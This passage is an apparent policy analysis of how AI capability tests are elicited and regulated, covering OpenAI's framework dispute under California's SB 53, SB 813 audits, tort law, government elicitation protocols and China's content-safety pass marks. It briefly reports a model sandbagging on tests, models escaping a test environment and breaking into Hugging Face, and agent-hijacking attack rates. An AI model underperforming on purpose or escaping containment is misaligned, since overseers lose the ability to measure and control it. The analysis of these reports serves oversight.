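The other evidence was mixed. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance on the simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that the model was still making progress on hard cyber tasks after 50 million or more tokens and tens of hours of work. But the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios that the security company Irregular gave it, and OpenAI's simulated networks had no active defenders who might have stopped it. The Midas Project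 pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for autonomous work, so OpenAI could not prove that the new one lacked the ability.

OpenAI used different defaults for cyber and autonomy in the same document. It treated the model as High in cyber because it could not rule that out, though it had no definitive evidence that the model was at that level. It treated the model as lacking autonomy when it had no evidence of the ability but could not measure it properly. If it had applied the cyber default to autonomy, it would have needed the safeguards even on its own reading of the framework. The framework did not specify which default to use when no test exists.

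The framework does include a rule on elicitation that favors caution. OpenAI committed to approximating the full capability that an adversary could extract, using the "best presently-available scaffolds" and a version of the model that rarely refuses. It also wrote that it regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". A low score on a proxy test for autonomy is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the ability. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes sandbagged on questions in subjects such as biology and chemistry. It did not report sandbagging on autonomy tests, but its finding is another reason to be careful with low scores from this model.

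The Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it could not comment on investigations or confirm or deny them. No suit or penalty over the release appears to have become public since. The Midas Project can't sue because only the Attorney General can take the matter to court. Gallagher complains that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model ships.

If the Attorney General sued, OpenAI's good faith would help it on only part of the case. SB 53 excuses misleading statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. It has no such exception for failing to comply with a framework, although a court could treat an honest misreading as less severe and set a lower penalty. The court would first have to decide whose understanding of an ambiguous framework counts. American courts often interpret contract terms that remain ambiguous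 against the party that wrote them. A similar approach would suit SB 53, because a company that benefits from its own unclear wording has little reason to improve it.

SB 53 also lets developers lawfully avoid a commitment by changing their framework. A developer that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, and the law does not clearly require the change to come before the release it affects. A company might therefore weaken a commitment on the day it ships a model and publish its justification a month later. OpenAI presented its note as a clarification, which in its view required no new version. The Midas Project argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

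The autonomy question came up again in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reported that the models had apparently worked independently for days. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now. The incident involved later models, so it does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy in February. But it suggests that it is risky to assume a model lacks this capability because there is "no evidence yet", when nobody can measure the capability well.

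Johnston and others also argued that the models had reached "Critical", the framework's highest level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified stronger safeguards. One way for a model to reach this level is to find working exploits "of all severity levels" in many hardened systems. Johnston conceded that this wording was open to dispute, because it was unclear whether the exploits in the Hugging Face attack were varied or severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the level. Nolan's July article calls the framework a voluntary commitment, whereas her February article called OpenAI's safety commitments legally binding. Both descriptions can be partly right, because OpenAI chose the framework's contents freely, but SB 53 obliges a developer to comply with whatever framework it publishes under the Act.

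Putting a number in a framework does not prevent this kind of argument. According to Gallagher, xAI promised in August 2025 not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on the MASK benchmark. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Google had committed to new evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities". When one of its products more than doubled its score on a reasoning benchmark, a spokesperson first replied that the evaluations of an older model still applied. Both disputes were about when a rule applied, and a pass mark or a token budget does not settle that.

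### SB 813, from a legal defence to an optional audit

SB 813 would have had private bodies, rather than developers, write the standards. The bill began in February 2025 as a measure on occupational therapy, but a month later its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the contents (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 813*, 2025). The new version would have let the Attorney General designate "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications.

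In April 2025 the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described the effect of certification as "civil immunity" for harm caused by a certified model. The law firm Pillsbury described it as an affirmative defence against certain claims, so the developer would have to raise it and prove that it held a certificate. Under either description, a valid certificate could have ended a covered case, regardless of later test results.

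The bill later lost that protection. By January 2026 it provided for a state commission on AI standards and for "independent verification organizations", according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The Business Software Alliance (2026), an industry group, still opposed the bill in late August. The version Newsom signed on 9 September did not include the commission. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the signed text, in which an audit under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

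| | The bill in spring 2025 | The law as signed in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves the private bodies | The Attorney General | The Government Operations Agency, which has until January 2028 to set the criteria |
| What the bodies do | Set standards and certify models and applications | Assess risks and audit, using methods they propose when they apply |
| Must developers take part? | No | No |
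| Effect in a lawsuit over harm | A defence for a certified developer | One piece of evidence |
| Effect of missing a standard | Possible loss of the certificate | No liability for that reason alone |

AB 1405, which Newsom signed on the same day, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Neither law specifies how hard an auditor must try to elicit a model's abilities. The agency could cover this in its criteria, because it must consider how applicants choose their metrics and methods. It must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

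Supporters of the 2025 design thought the scheme depended on the legal defence. Fathom, the organisation behind the bill, argued that developers would accept a "heightened" standard of care in exchange for less legal risk. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) quotes a Fathom representative as saying that the result would be "a system of less risk than the industry standard". The same reasoning applies to elicitation. A developer choosing between a 10-million-token test with no protection and a 100-million-token test with a good defence has a reason to run the larger one. Without the defence, the audit costs money and may produce a document that a victim's lawyer could use against the developer.

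Private certifiers may also keep up with the technology better than a legislature can. Gallagher reports that Dean Ball, who helped develop Fathom's idea, has argued that AI changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. She accepts that policymakers shouldn't write the technical standards, but thinks the companies shouldn't either. As an alternative, she cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark for "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the outcomes and licensed private bodies compete to develop methods for achieving them. A certifier that tests models from several developers would also learn how quickly each model's scores rise with tokens, which a single developer can't easily learn about its rivals.

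Competition is also the main weakness of the design. Suppose three certifiers allow 10, 30 and 100 million tokens per attempt, and their certificates give the same legal protection. A developer that suspects its model can do more with more tokens will choose the first, to avoid the safeguards or delay that a high score would bring. The testing fee hardly affects the choice, because at the token price assumed earlier the largest run costs only about €18,000 more than the smallest. The strictest certifier loses customers and has to lower its token budget or close. Certifiers can compete on speed and price without this problem only if somebody else sets the minimum effort.

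A certifier that depends on a few large customers has a reason to keep them happy, so capture can happen without bribery. According to LegiPlex, a bill-tracking service, critics worried that accountability for negligence would weaken if certifiers lost their independence from developers. Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* welcomed the idea as novel but urged caution about deciding too early who certifies. The signed law bars an organisation from accepting payment that depends on the result of its assessment, and requires the agency to consider whether the organisation is free from the control of the company it assesses. But the developer can still choose its auditor, pay it, and hire a different one next year.

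The state would offer better protection by re-testing a sample of the models each organisation has approved and suspending any organisation whose scores are repeatedly far too low. SB 813 does not provide for these re-tests, but the agency must develop procedures for suspending organisations over lapses in standards or competence, so it could use the results.

Under the two laws together, an auditor could also accurately confirm that a company followed a framework that commits it to very little. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that checks whether a company has the internal controls it needs to comply with state law. For dangerous capabilities, that law is mainly SB 53, under which the developer writes its own requirements. Gallagher makes this point about Anthropic's compliance framework, which she thinks would easily pass an audit.

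### Custom and compliance in American tort law

The signed version of SB 813 is close to the ordinary rule in American tort law, the law under which victims sue for harm. The best-known case is *The T.J. Hooper*, which a federal appeals court in New York decided in 1932. Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in March 1928 when a storm sank two of the barges. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their masters missed weather forecasts that would have led a careful master to seek shelter. Reliable sets were cheap, but most tug owners had not adopted them.

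The tug owner could therefore say that it had followed industry practice. Judge Learned Hand accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Courts decide what care requires, and some precautions are so important that even their universal neglect is no excuse. The same argument applies quite directly to elicitation. If every developer tests with 10 million tokens while a free harness and a larger budget would reveal much more, that practice is evidence of reasonable care but not a defence.

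Compliance with a law or regulation receives similar treatment. Courts often follow the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a summary of the law written by the judges, lawyers and academics of the American Law Institute. Under section 4(a), a product that breaks an applicable safety statute or regulation is defective with respect to the risk that the rule was meant to reduce. Under section 4(b), a court should consider a product's compliance but may still find it defective. The two subsections differ because a safety rule is normally a minimum, so a manufacturer that meets it may still have had a cheap way to make its product safer.

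Like section 4(b), SB 813 treats an audit under a recognised standard as relevant but not conclusive, but failing to meet such a standard does not create liability on its own. That makes sense for a voluntary scheme, because a developer that never agreed to a standard has not broken any rule by ignoring it.

Under the Restatement's official comments, a court may occasionally treat compliance as enough if the rule is recent, addresses the very issue in the case, and came from a full and fair process that drew on real expertise. A prescribed elicitation protocol could meet these conditions when published but no longer count as recent within a year. The requirement of a full and fair process counts against a framework that the developer wrote for itself, even if it is recent and specific. Some areas also have outright immunity, usually because a legislature created it or because federal law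 displaces state claims. It is still unsettled whether courts will treat an AI model as a "product", but following a statute is ordinarily not a complete defence in negligence cases either.

### The 40-task dispute in California

Suppose the developer in the invented dispute falls under SB 53. The Act gives no California agency the power to test the developer's model, so in this version an independent evaluator runs the second test and publishes the result. As before, the model solved 8 of 40 tasks in the first test and 24 in the second, which used ten times as many tokens and a newer harness.

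The Attorney General would first read the developer's framework, which requires special safeguards when the model solves at least 50% of the tasks. If the framework sets the budget at 10 million tokens, the developer complied and the case under SB 53 probably fails. If it doesn't mention a budget, the developer can say that it always meant 50% at 10 million tokens, and the dispute will resemble the one over GPT-5.3-Codex. The Attorney General can answer that a reader would understand the threshold to be about what the model can do, not what it did with one budget.

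The developer would be in more trouble if it had copied OpenAI's wording, because it would have promised to approximate the full capability that an adversary could extract. If the old harness solves 22 tasks with the larger budget, an adversary could have found the capability for about €20,000, and the developer would struggle to show that it kept its promise. If the old harness solves 9 and the new one appeared only after the release, the developer did use the best scaffold then available, but it would still have to show that it had treated its 20% as a lower bound, for example by adding a margin for better tools. Under SB 53, the developer would risk a penalty for the more careful wording that it would have avoided with the vaguer wording, although the penalty is at most $1 million per violation.

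If a criminal used the model to shut down a hospital's network and the hospital sued for negligence, the cap would no longer apply. The developer could show that its competitors also tested with about 10 million tokens, and the hospital could cite *The T.J. Hooper* in reply. If the old harness reaches 22, the hospital could argue that spending another €18,000, a small sum compared with the harm, would have revealed the danger. The developer could still point out that the confidence interval around 60% includes 50%, but this would help it less than against a fine, because a civil claimant generally has to show only that something is more likely than not. If all success rates seemed equally likely beforehand, 24 successes in 40 make it about 90% likely that the true rate is above half.

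Under the 2025 version of SB 813, a certificate from the certifier that allowed 10 million tokens could have ended the hospital's case at this point, even if the other two certifiers would have refused one. Under the signed law, the jury would hear about the audit and its token budget. The hospital would still have to prove that the developer would have added safeguards after a better test, and that those safeguards would have stopped the attack.

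## Elicitation protocols published by the UK and US governments

The California agency that will approve auditors under SB 813 has to judge their methods, and the AI Office has to decide what "state-of-the-art" elicitation means in a given case. Both could save a lot of work by adopting an existing technical document. One candidate is a checklist that the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests the most capable models, wrote for its own researchers. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025 in the institute's *Science of Evaluations* series, explains the checklist.

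In the United States, CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. In January 2026 it released a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations, which are sets of questions or tasks that software marks without a person judging each answer. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described the practices as preliminary and their adoption as voluntary. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the network"), a group of ten governments counting the European Union as one, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for outside evaluators. The guide builds on the American draft and refers readers to the British checklist for details.

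Two other candidates come from outside government. METR (2024), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, published an example protocol for testing whether a model could cause catastrophic harm by acting on its own, along with guidelines on elicitation. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for what developers should report about their tests.

None of these documents is binding. To turn one into a legal minimum, a regulator needs clauses that an official can check from written records and that a developer can confirm it has met on the day of the test.

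### Elicitation as an experiment

The UK checklist treats elicitation as a scientific experiment. Researchers choose a baseline set-up whose score the improved one has to beat, choose a type of analysis, and run a pilot study. They also have to guard against data leakage, which occurs when the model or its harness has already been exposed to material in the final test.

The institute justifies this care with research in which elicitation improved a model's performance about as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. Two competent testers could therefore report very different scores for the same model, and without a common baseline nobody could tell why.

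The invented dispute has exactly this problem. Arranged as an experiment, it has four possible runs, and the parties have done two of them.

| | 10 million tokens per attempt | 100 million tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's harness | 8 of 40 tasks | Not run |
| Regulator's harness | Not run | 24 of 40 tasks |

At the €5 per million tokens assumed earlier, the missing runs would cost €20,000 and €2,000. A smaller pilot could answer much of the question. For €2,000, the parties could retry four of the 32 tasks that the developer's agent failed, using the old harness with 100 million tokens each. If the old harness can solve 22 tasks on the larger budget, including the original 8, there is a 91% chance that at least one of the four retries succeeds. If it can solve only 9, the chance is 12.5%. Even one success would be strong evidence that the budget was the problem, and the developer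 could have run the same pilot before release.

The institute's researchers report negative results so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments. In a dispute, such results would also help a developer justify its token budget, as trial runs on file would under the EU Code.

Other parts of the checklist would make poor law. It covers prompt design, harness construction and the repair of "egregious failures", and it encourages researchers to exhaust the prompting techniques that could improve performance. That is a sensible goal for a research team, but no developer could prove in court that it had tried them all. The institute calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and treats the more intuitive parts as evolving norms that a working group maintains. A regulator could copy the requirement for a baseline and a pilot almost word for word, but it would have to leave the more intuitive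 parts to practitioners.

The institute also varies elicitation to model attackers with different technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. The EU Code's minimum for misuse is based on the same idea. The institute's article does not estimate what any type of attacker would spend, so it would not settle whether the developer should have planned for a lone criminal or an organised group.

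### Tuning on some tasks and scoring on others

If testers try many prompts on the tasks that produce the final score and keep the best one, some of the improvement will be luck. Suppose a model has a one-in-five chance of solving each of 40 tasks, and testers try ten equally good prompts. The model will solve 8 tasks on average, but with the best of the ten prompts it will typically solve about 12. Reporting only the best score would put the model at 30% instead of 20%.

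METR's guidelines (2024) had testers elicit on a development set and then score the model on separate tasks. Sixteen months later, the UK checklist also warned against leakage, and the network now recommends three sets with no overlap. Testers explore by hand on 2 to 5 items, tune prompts and settings on 70–80% of the items, and keep 20–30% for the score they report, which they should not look at while tuning. The network calls failure to keep the data apart one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

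These are the most specific numbers in any of the government texts, but putting them straight into law would be a mistake for small sets of tasks. With 40 tasks, the rule leaves 8 to 12 for the final score. If the developer's harness solved 2 of 10 and the regulator's solved 6 of 10, the 95% confidence intervals would be roughly 6% to 51% and 31% to 83%. These overlap, so a gap that was clear with 40 tasks would become doubtful with 10. To keep 40 tasks for scoring, testers would need between about 130 and 200 in all. The network describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size of the exploratory and tuning sets usually matters more. A legal minimum should therefore fix the number of untouched tasks and leave the shares to the tester.

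The separation rule is easy to check because logs record when testers first ran each task. But it would rarely catch a developer that tests too little, because leakage and overfitting inflate scores, and a developer that wants to release its model has no reason to exaggerate its dangerous abilities. The rule is more useful for protecting the developer from an inflated score produced by the regulator. If the regulator's engineers had refined their new harness on the same 40 tasks, the developer could fairly ask whether the model would still score 60% on new ones.

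CAISI and the UK institute used held-out tasks in a joint test of agent hijacking, in which an attacker tries to take control of an AI agent. They tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted previously tested attacks much better than its predecessor. The strongest of those attacks succeeded 11% of the time. NIST reported that the red team then developed new attacks on a random subset of tasks and tried them on the rest, where the strongest succeeded 81% of the time. Because the red team had not practised on those tasks, overfitting is unlikely to explain the increase.

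That exercise measured how well a model withstands attack, not how much elicitation raises scores on capability tests. It also did not have two teams run the same protocol separately, so it does not show how far results depend on the tester. But both kinds of test can mislead in the same way, since a weak attack makes a model look robust just as weak elicitation makes it look harmless. A fixed legal test based on the older attacks would have recorded only the 11% result.

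The exercise also bears on whether a protocol should use the same set-up for every model. According to the network, testers should mark answers the same way for every model, but may vary prompts and settings when the aim is to find out what a model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may hold another back. A law that prescribed one harness for all developers would make scores easier to compare, but some scores would be too low.

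### When a tester may stop

Only METR's guidelines come close to giving a stopping rule, and theirs is based on failures rather than tokens. Testers run the agent on the development tasks, read the failed attempts and sort them by cause. Spurious failures, such as those caused by a broken tool in the harness, reveal little about the model's ability. Testers can count such a run as a success, patch the problem by hand, or fix the cause and run the task again. Other failures reflect real limits, which testers make a "good-faith best effort" to overcome on the development tasks but leave alone in the final test.

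METR calls another group of failures "tradeoffs". Testers may treat these as spurious, or work on them during development and accept any that remain at the end. Testers who work on them should fix at least the five most important types of failure.

Suppose that in the invented dispute the developer's 32 failures consisted of 16 attempts that ran out of tokens, 6 refusals, 4 terminal crashes, and 6 attempts in which the agent pursued a wrong idea to the end. Running out of tokens is by far the most common cause. Under METR's procedure, the developer would have had to address it whichever of METR's labels a tester gave it, most obviously by raising the token budget on the development tasks. Under a fixed minimum of 10 million tokens, the developer could have stopped without doing this extra work.

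The duty to fix the main causes of failure is the most promising idea in these documents for a legal minimum, because it adjusts to the model under test. If agents in two years fail for a reason nobody has thought of, the duty will cover it. An auditor could also read a sample of the failed attempts and check whether the developer sorted them correctly by cause.

It still needs work before it could bind anyone. A developer could split one cause into several and "fix" the easy ones, or merge several into one and claim to have covered everything. The developer would also need to know when a fix is good enough, and METR's standard for that is a "reasonable approach". A regulator could narrow both gaps by, for example, defining an important type as any cause that accounts for at least a tenth of the failures, and treating it as fixed when doubling the effort again no longer reduces its share.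 Some arguments about labels would remain.

METR designed its example protocol so that a small team should be able to complete it in around a month with a few million dollars, which METR considered cheap compared with training a frontier model. That is about as long as the 20 business days that the EU Code gives as an example of enough time. METR also wanted a protocol that was not overly conservative. If a test flags too many harmless models as dangerous, companies lose their reason to take it seriously. The budget is a 2024 estimate for a whole set of autonomy tests, so it is a poor guide to what a cyber test should cost now.

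No later document has clearly replaced METR's example protocol. The network's July 2026 guide does not cover tests of agents, although the network thinks many of the guide's practices apply to them too. For agent tests, the network still refers evaluators to METR's protocol, NIST AI 800-2 and academic work.

Ten governments have not agreed on a minimum effort, even for simpler tests. The network has not settled whether versions of an evaluation that use less computing power count as good practice, or what an evaluator with little money should do first. It recommends making several attempts per item and calculating how many items a test needs, but leaves the figures to the evaluator. Its definition of elicitation is also looser than the Code's. Testers should bring out a model's abilities "at a level relevant to the evaluation objective", which, according to the glossary, does not always mean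 the upper limit. A developer that defined its objective as typical use could follow the guide and still fall short of the Code.

### What a developer has to report

McCaslin and colleagues avoided the question of effort in STREAM, their standard for how model reports cover benchmarks on chemical and biological risks. Model reports are the documents that developers publish with a new model. Most of STREAM's 28 criteria have two levels, and a report earns half a point for reaching the minimum and a full point for reaching the higher level. Three criteria concern elicitation.

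| Subject | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which versions the testers used, whether any was identical to the released one, and whether its safeguards were in place | An estimate of the difference in capability, if the testers used only other versions |
| Safeguards | Which safeguards were active, and whether testers tried to get round them | How hard they tried, or why they didn't, and how far refusals affected the result |
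| Techniques | Prompting, sampling, tools, harness and any fine-tuning | The same in much more detail, with the data used for fine-tuning, sampling settings and limits on time or tokens |

The token limit appears only in the right-hand column, so the developer in the invented dispute could have met the minimum on techniques without reporting its 10-million-token budget. A regulator that adopts STREAM should therefore require full credit on this criterion, because anyone assessing the dispute would first need to know the budget.

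A criterion from another part of STREAM may help even more. It requires reports to give results from other testing conditions, such as a different harness or different safeguards, or to state that the developer did not try any. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate it with a fictional model that scores 47.3% in the standard set-up, 52.6% with a better harness, and 63.7% when it also gets more resources and testers count the best of five attempts. The example has the same flaw as the regulator's re-test, because the last step changes two things at once and readers cannot tell how much of the 11-point gain came from each. Still, a reader who sees all three scores will not mistake 47.3% for the model's limit.

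STREAM acknowledges that a report can score well even if the tests behind it are "highly flawed", because it assesses how tests are reported. This is a large limitation, but a weak test is much easier to challenge once its details are public, and McCaslin and colleagues included criteria that expose weak reasoning. Under these criteria, developers should state, for example, which score would have convinced them that the model lacked the ability, and whether they chose that score before or after the test.

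STREAM would be easier to turn into law than any of the protocols. McCaslin and colleagues preferred concrete questions to vague ones, consulted 23 experts, and had five people grade two real model reports to see whether their results were similar, then adjusted the wording. If publishing a detail would be dangerous, the developer can give it to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include that body's statement in the report. The EU Code already requires developers to describe their elicitation to the AI Office but doesn't specify the level of detail, which STREAM could do. McCaslin and colleagues expect that extending STREAM from biology and chemistry to cyber would be fairly simple.

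The network also says that evaluators should keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs, the model's provider and version, the exact version of the test code, and the settings. They should record each change they made during tuning, why they made it and what effect it had. Good engineers ordinarily keep such records, and in a dispute a court could use them to reconstruct a test that nobody could otherwise repeat. It could not do so from the five random samples that the Code requires.

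Testers can go further and write down their plan before they get the model, a practice called preregistration, which the network's glossary counts as best practice. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for it. Two of the co-authors, Carlos Mougan and Wout Schellaert, work at the AI Office, so people inside the regulator have thought about what such a plan should contain, though this does not make the protocol Commission policy. For elicitation, the most useful part of a plan would be a stopping rule. A developer might commit to doubling the token budget until two doublings in a row add no more than one solved task. Anyone disputing whether 10 million tokens were enough could then check the log.

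### From advice to a legal minimum

| Document | What it fixes | What it leaves open | Could a law copy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK protocol | A baseline, a pilot and a chosen type of analysis | How far to go with prompts and harness | The experimental steps, yes |
| The network's guide | Separate tasks for tuning and scoring; logs; a list of settings to record | Tokens, attempts and number of tasks | Yes for separation and records, no for the percentages |
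| METR's guidelines | How to deal with each kind of failure, with five types as a minimum for some | What a type is, and when it is fixed | Only with definitions |
| STREAM | What to report | How well to test | Yes, at the level of full credit |

NIST AI 800-2 is harder to classify because it is unfinished. NIST took comments until 31 March 2026 and does not appear to have issued a final version. The network's guide still linked to the initial draft in July. NIST's earlier draft on managing the risk that people misuse powerful models went through two versions, and NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) gave March 2025 as the deadline for comments on the second. A law that referred to such documents would require developers to follow either a text that NIST calls preliminary or whatever NIST publishes next.

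American policy also seems to be moving away from a single protocol. In August 2026 NIST (2026) opened comments on another draft, NIST AI 200-2, which gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own evaluations. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this method with "one-size-fits-all tests". The Secretary of Commerce had already told CAISI in June 2025 to help industry develop voluntary standards. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI will keep advocating for US interests within the network. The US looks unlikely to agree to a binding minimum for now.

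Voluntary texts can gain legal weight without any such agreement. A large developer in California that promises in its framework to follow NIST AI 800-2 would have to do so. In a negligence case, a hospital's lawyer could show the jury the network's guide and ask why the developer had kept no record of the settings it tried. According to the Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), submitted to CAISI, evaluation results increasingly inform regulatory compliance, third-party credentialing and insurance underwriting. If that trend continues, insurers may enforce some of these practices before regulators do.

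If these protocols were compulsory, a company whose tuning records might end up in front of the AI Office would have a reason to run fewer experiments, or to run them informally and keep no notes. Researchers at the UK institute can share their failed experiments freely because nobody will fine them for what the failures reveal. The risk is greatest with a rule that requires developers to record experiments but not to run any. METR's duty to work on the main causes of failure would offset this risk, since a developer with no recorded experiments could not show that it had complied.

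### The 40-task dispute under the published protocols

Neither party has done all the work the UK protocol calls for. The developer ran a baseline but no elicitation experiment. The regulator changed two things before comparing its result with that baseline, so it cannot attribute the gain to either one. The protocol does not settle whether 10 million tokens were adequate, but the €2,000 pilot would show both parties what to investigate next.

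The network's guide warns that models may search online for the answers to a benchmark, and recommends switching off internet access unless a task needs it. If the logs of the re-test show that the agent copied 5 of its 24 solutions from the web, the remaining 19 give a score of 47.5%, below the developer's threshold of 50%. The guide would also count against the developer if the developer had kept no record of the settings it tried. However, the developer could point out that the guide does not officially cover agent tasks like these.

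The developer fares worst under METR's guidelines, because half of the model's failures came from running out of tokens and the developer released it without trying a larger budget. If the old harness solves 22 tasks with 100 million tokens, METR's procedure would very probably have revealed this before release. If it solves 9, a developer following the procedure would have tried the larger budget, gained one task, and turned to refusals and crashes. Any remaining failures would then count as real, and the developer would have a respectable case that it had done what anyone could reasonably expect.

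STREAM would not settle the argument about adequacy. To earn full credit, however, the developer's report would have had to give the limit of 10 million tokens and either list other set-ups or admit that there were none. An official could then have asked for the larger run on the day of release, six months before the re-test.

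## China's numerical tests for generative AI services

Since February 2024, China has had a language model test with a fixed number of questions and a fixed pass mark. The test checks whether a model's answers contain unlawful or harmful content. It does not measure dangerous capability, but it shows the effects a numerical rule can have when hundreds of companies must follow it.

The legal basis for the tests is Article 17 of the Interim Measures on generative AI services (July 2023), which calls for a security assessment. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, set out the details in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document numbered TC260-003. According to SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China, the document establishes a clear standard for the Article 17 assessment. A national standard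 based on it, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025 as GB/T 45654-2025. Its drafters included Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, all of which have their own models to test.

### The numbers

The provider first writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. Eight of the risks are breaches of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion of state power or promoting terrorism, and nine are kinds of discrimination. The other fourteen include disclosing trade secrets, damaging people's reputations and giving badly inaccurate answers in a medical information service. The bank must have at least 50 questions for each of the first 17 risks and at least 20 for each of the rest.

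The provider then draws at least 1,000 questions at random, puts them to the model and has people mark the answers. An answer is acceptable if it contains none of the 31 risks, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. Software marks further samples of the same size against the same pass mark. The 2024 document has two of these software checks, one using keywords and the other using a classification model, which sorts text into categories. The 2025 standard combines the two checks.

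Two smaller question banks, each with at least 500 questions, test when the model refuses. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300 or more questions that it should refuse. It may refuse no more than 5% of a second sample, made up of questions it should answer on subjects such as Chinese history, ethnicity, gender and health. Without the second limit, a model that refused everything would pass, because a refusal contains none of the 31 risks.

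| | TC260-003 (2024) | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Question bank | 2,000 or more; recommended | 2,000 or more; reference appendix |
| Renewal of the bank | At least monthly; recommended | At least monthly; reference appendix |
| Sample for each check | 1,000 or more; required | 1,000 or more; reference appendix |
| Acceptable answers | At least 90%; required | At least 90%; required by the main text |
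| Refusals where the model should refuse | At least 95%; required | At least 95%; reference appendix |
| Refusals where it should answer | At most 5%; required | At most 5%; reference appendix |

The 2025 standard is looser than it looks because its main text includes only the 90% figure, and the other numbers are in an appendix of assessment methods "for reference". A provider that drew 200 questions could still claim to have reached 90%, though it would have to explain why it had not followed the reference method. China also classes *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025) as a recommended standard, so its practical force comes mostly from the filing procedure.

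### How the result feeds the filing

Providers whose services can influence public opinion or mobilise people must file them through local offices of the internet regulator, as Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) explains. Under the 2024 document, the provider submits its assessment report with the filing. It can do the assessment itself or hire an outside agency.

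The assessment report gives a separate result for each provision ("conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable"), with evidence. An in-house report needs at least three signatures, from the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the safety assessment and the person in charge of the assessment's legal part. If a provider misses one requirement, the overall conclusion is "partially met". The document does not specify whether the regulator will accept a filing with that conclusion, so a provider that knows its score still can't be certain of the outcome.

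TC260-003 also allows a provider to depart from a provision of the protocol. The provider records "does not conform" for that provision, explains its alternative measures and proves that they achieve the same safety effect. The 2025 standard has no such clause, but one is less necessary there because its methods are only for reference.

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives a total of 748 for the end of 2025, so 497 services joined in ten months. Kaplow favoured rules for cases like this, where many parties do much the same thing.

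Another 955 applications use a filed model directly, for example through a programming interface, and only have to register with a local office, so one company's filing can support many products. The same arrangement would be risky for dangerous-capability tests, because an application may give the model tools and memory that the filed service lacked.

### What the pass mark settles

A provider can check before launch whether it meets the numbers. If 930 of 1,000 answers are acceptable, it has reached the pass mark, with no need to discuss the state of the art. The sample is also large enough to limit the role of luck. If each draw comes from a wide pool of questions, a model whose true rate of acceptable answers is 88% has about a 3% chance of passing a single check, while one with a true rate of 92% has about a 99% chance. A borderline model can still improve its chances by repeating the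 test with new draws. At a true rate of 89%, it has about a one in six chance of passing on each draw, and neither document limits the number of draws.

The average score does not show which risks a model fails on. In a bank of 2,000 questions, a risk with the minimum of 20 accounts for 1% of the total. A model could therefore fail every question on nine such risks out of the 31, answer the rest acceptably, and still expect to score 91%. A regulator may be able to accept this for unlawful content. It would not work for a test of whether a model can help to build a weapon, because nobody would accept that good answers on discrimination make up for dangerous ones.

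The rule also leaves more room for dispute than a single agreed exam would, because each provider writes its own questions. The documents specify the number of questions and the topics they cover, but not their difficulty. Both documents are meant as a reference for the authorities as well as for providers, so a regulator could use the same method with its own questions. If those questions were harder, the regulator could get 80% from a service whose provider reported 95%, and the two would then disagree about whose questions were fair.

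CSET, which translated both documents, thought it was unclear how enforceable the stricter parts of the 2025 standard were, given the fierce competition and rapid release of models in China.

### What the test leaves out

The Chinese figures count questions and answers, whereas the hours target in the EU's second draft measured engineers' effort. Neither document sets a number of attempts per question, a token budget or a harness, and neither calls for fine-tuning the model or switching off its refusals before testing. A provider that typed in each of its 1,000 questions once would meet the sampling requirement.

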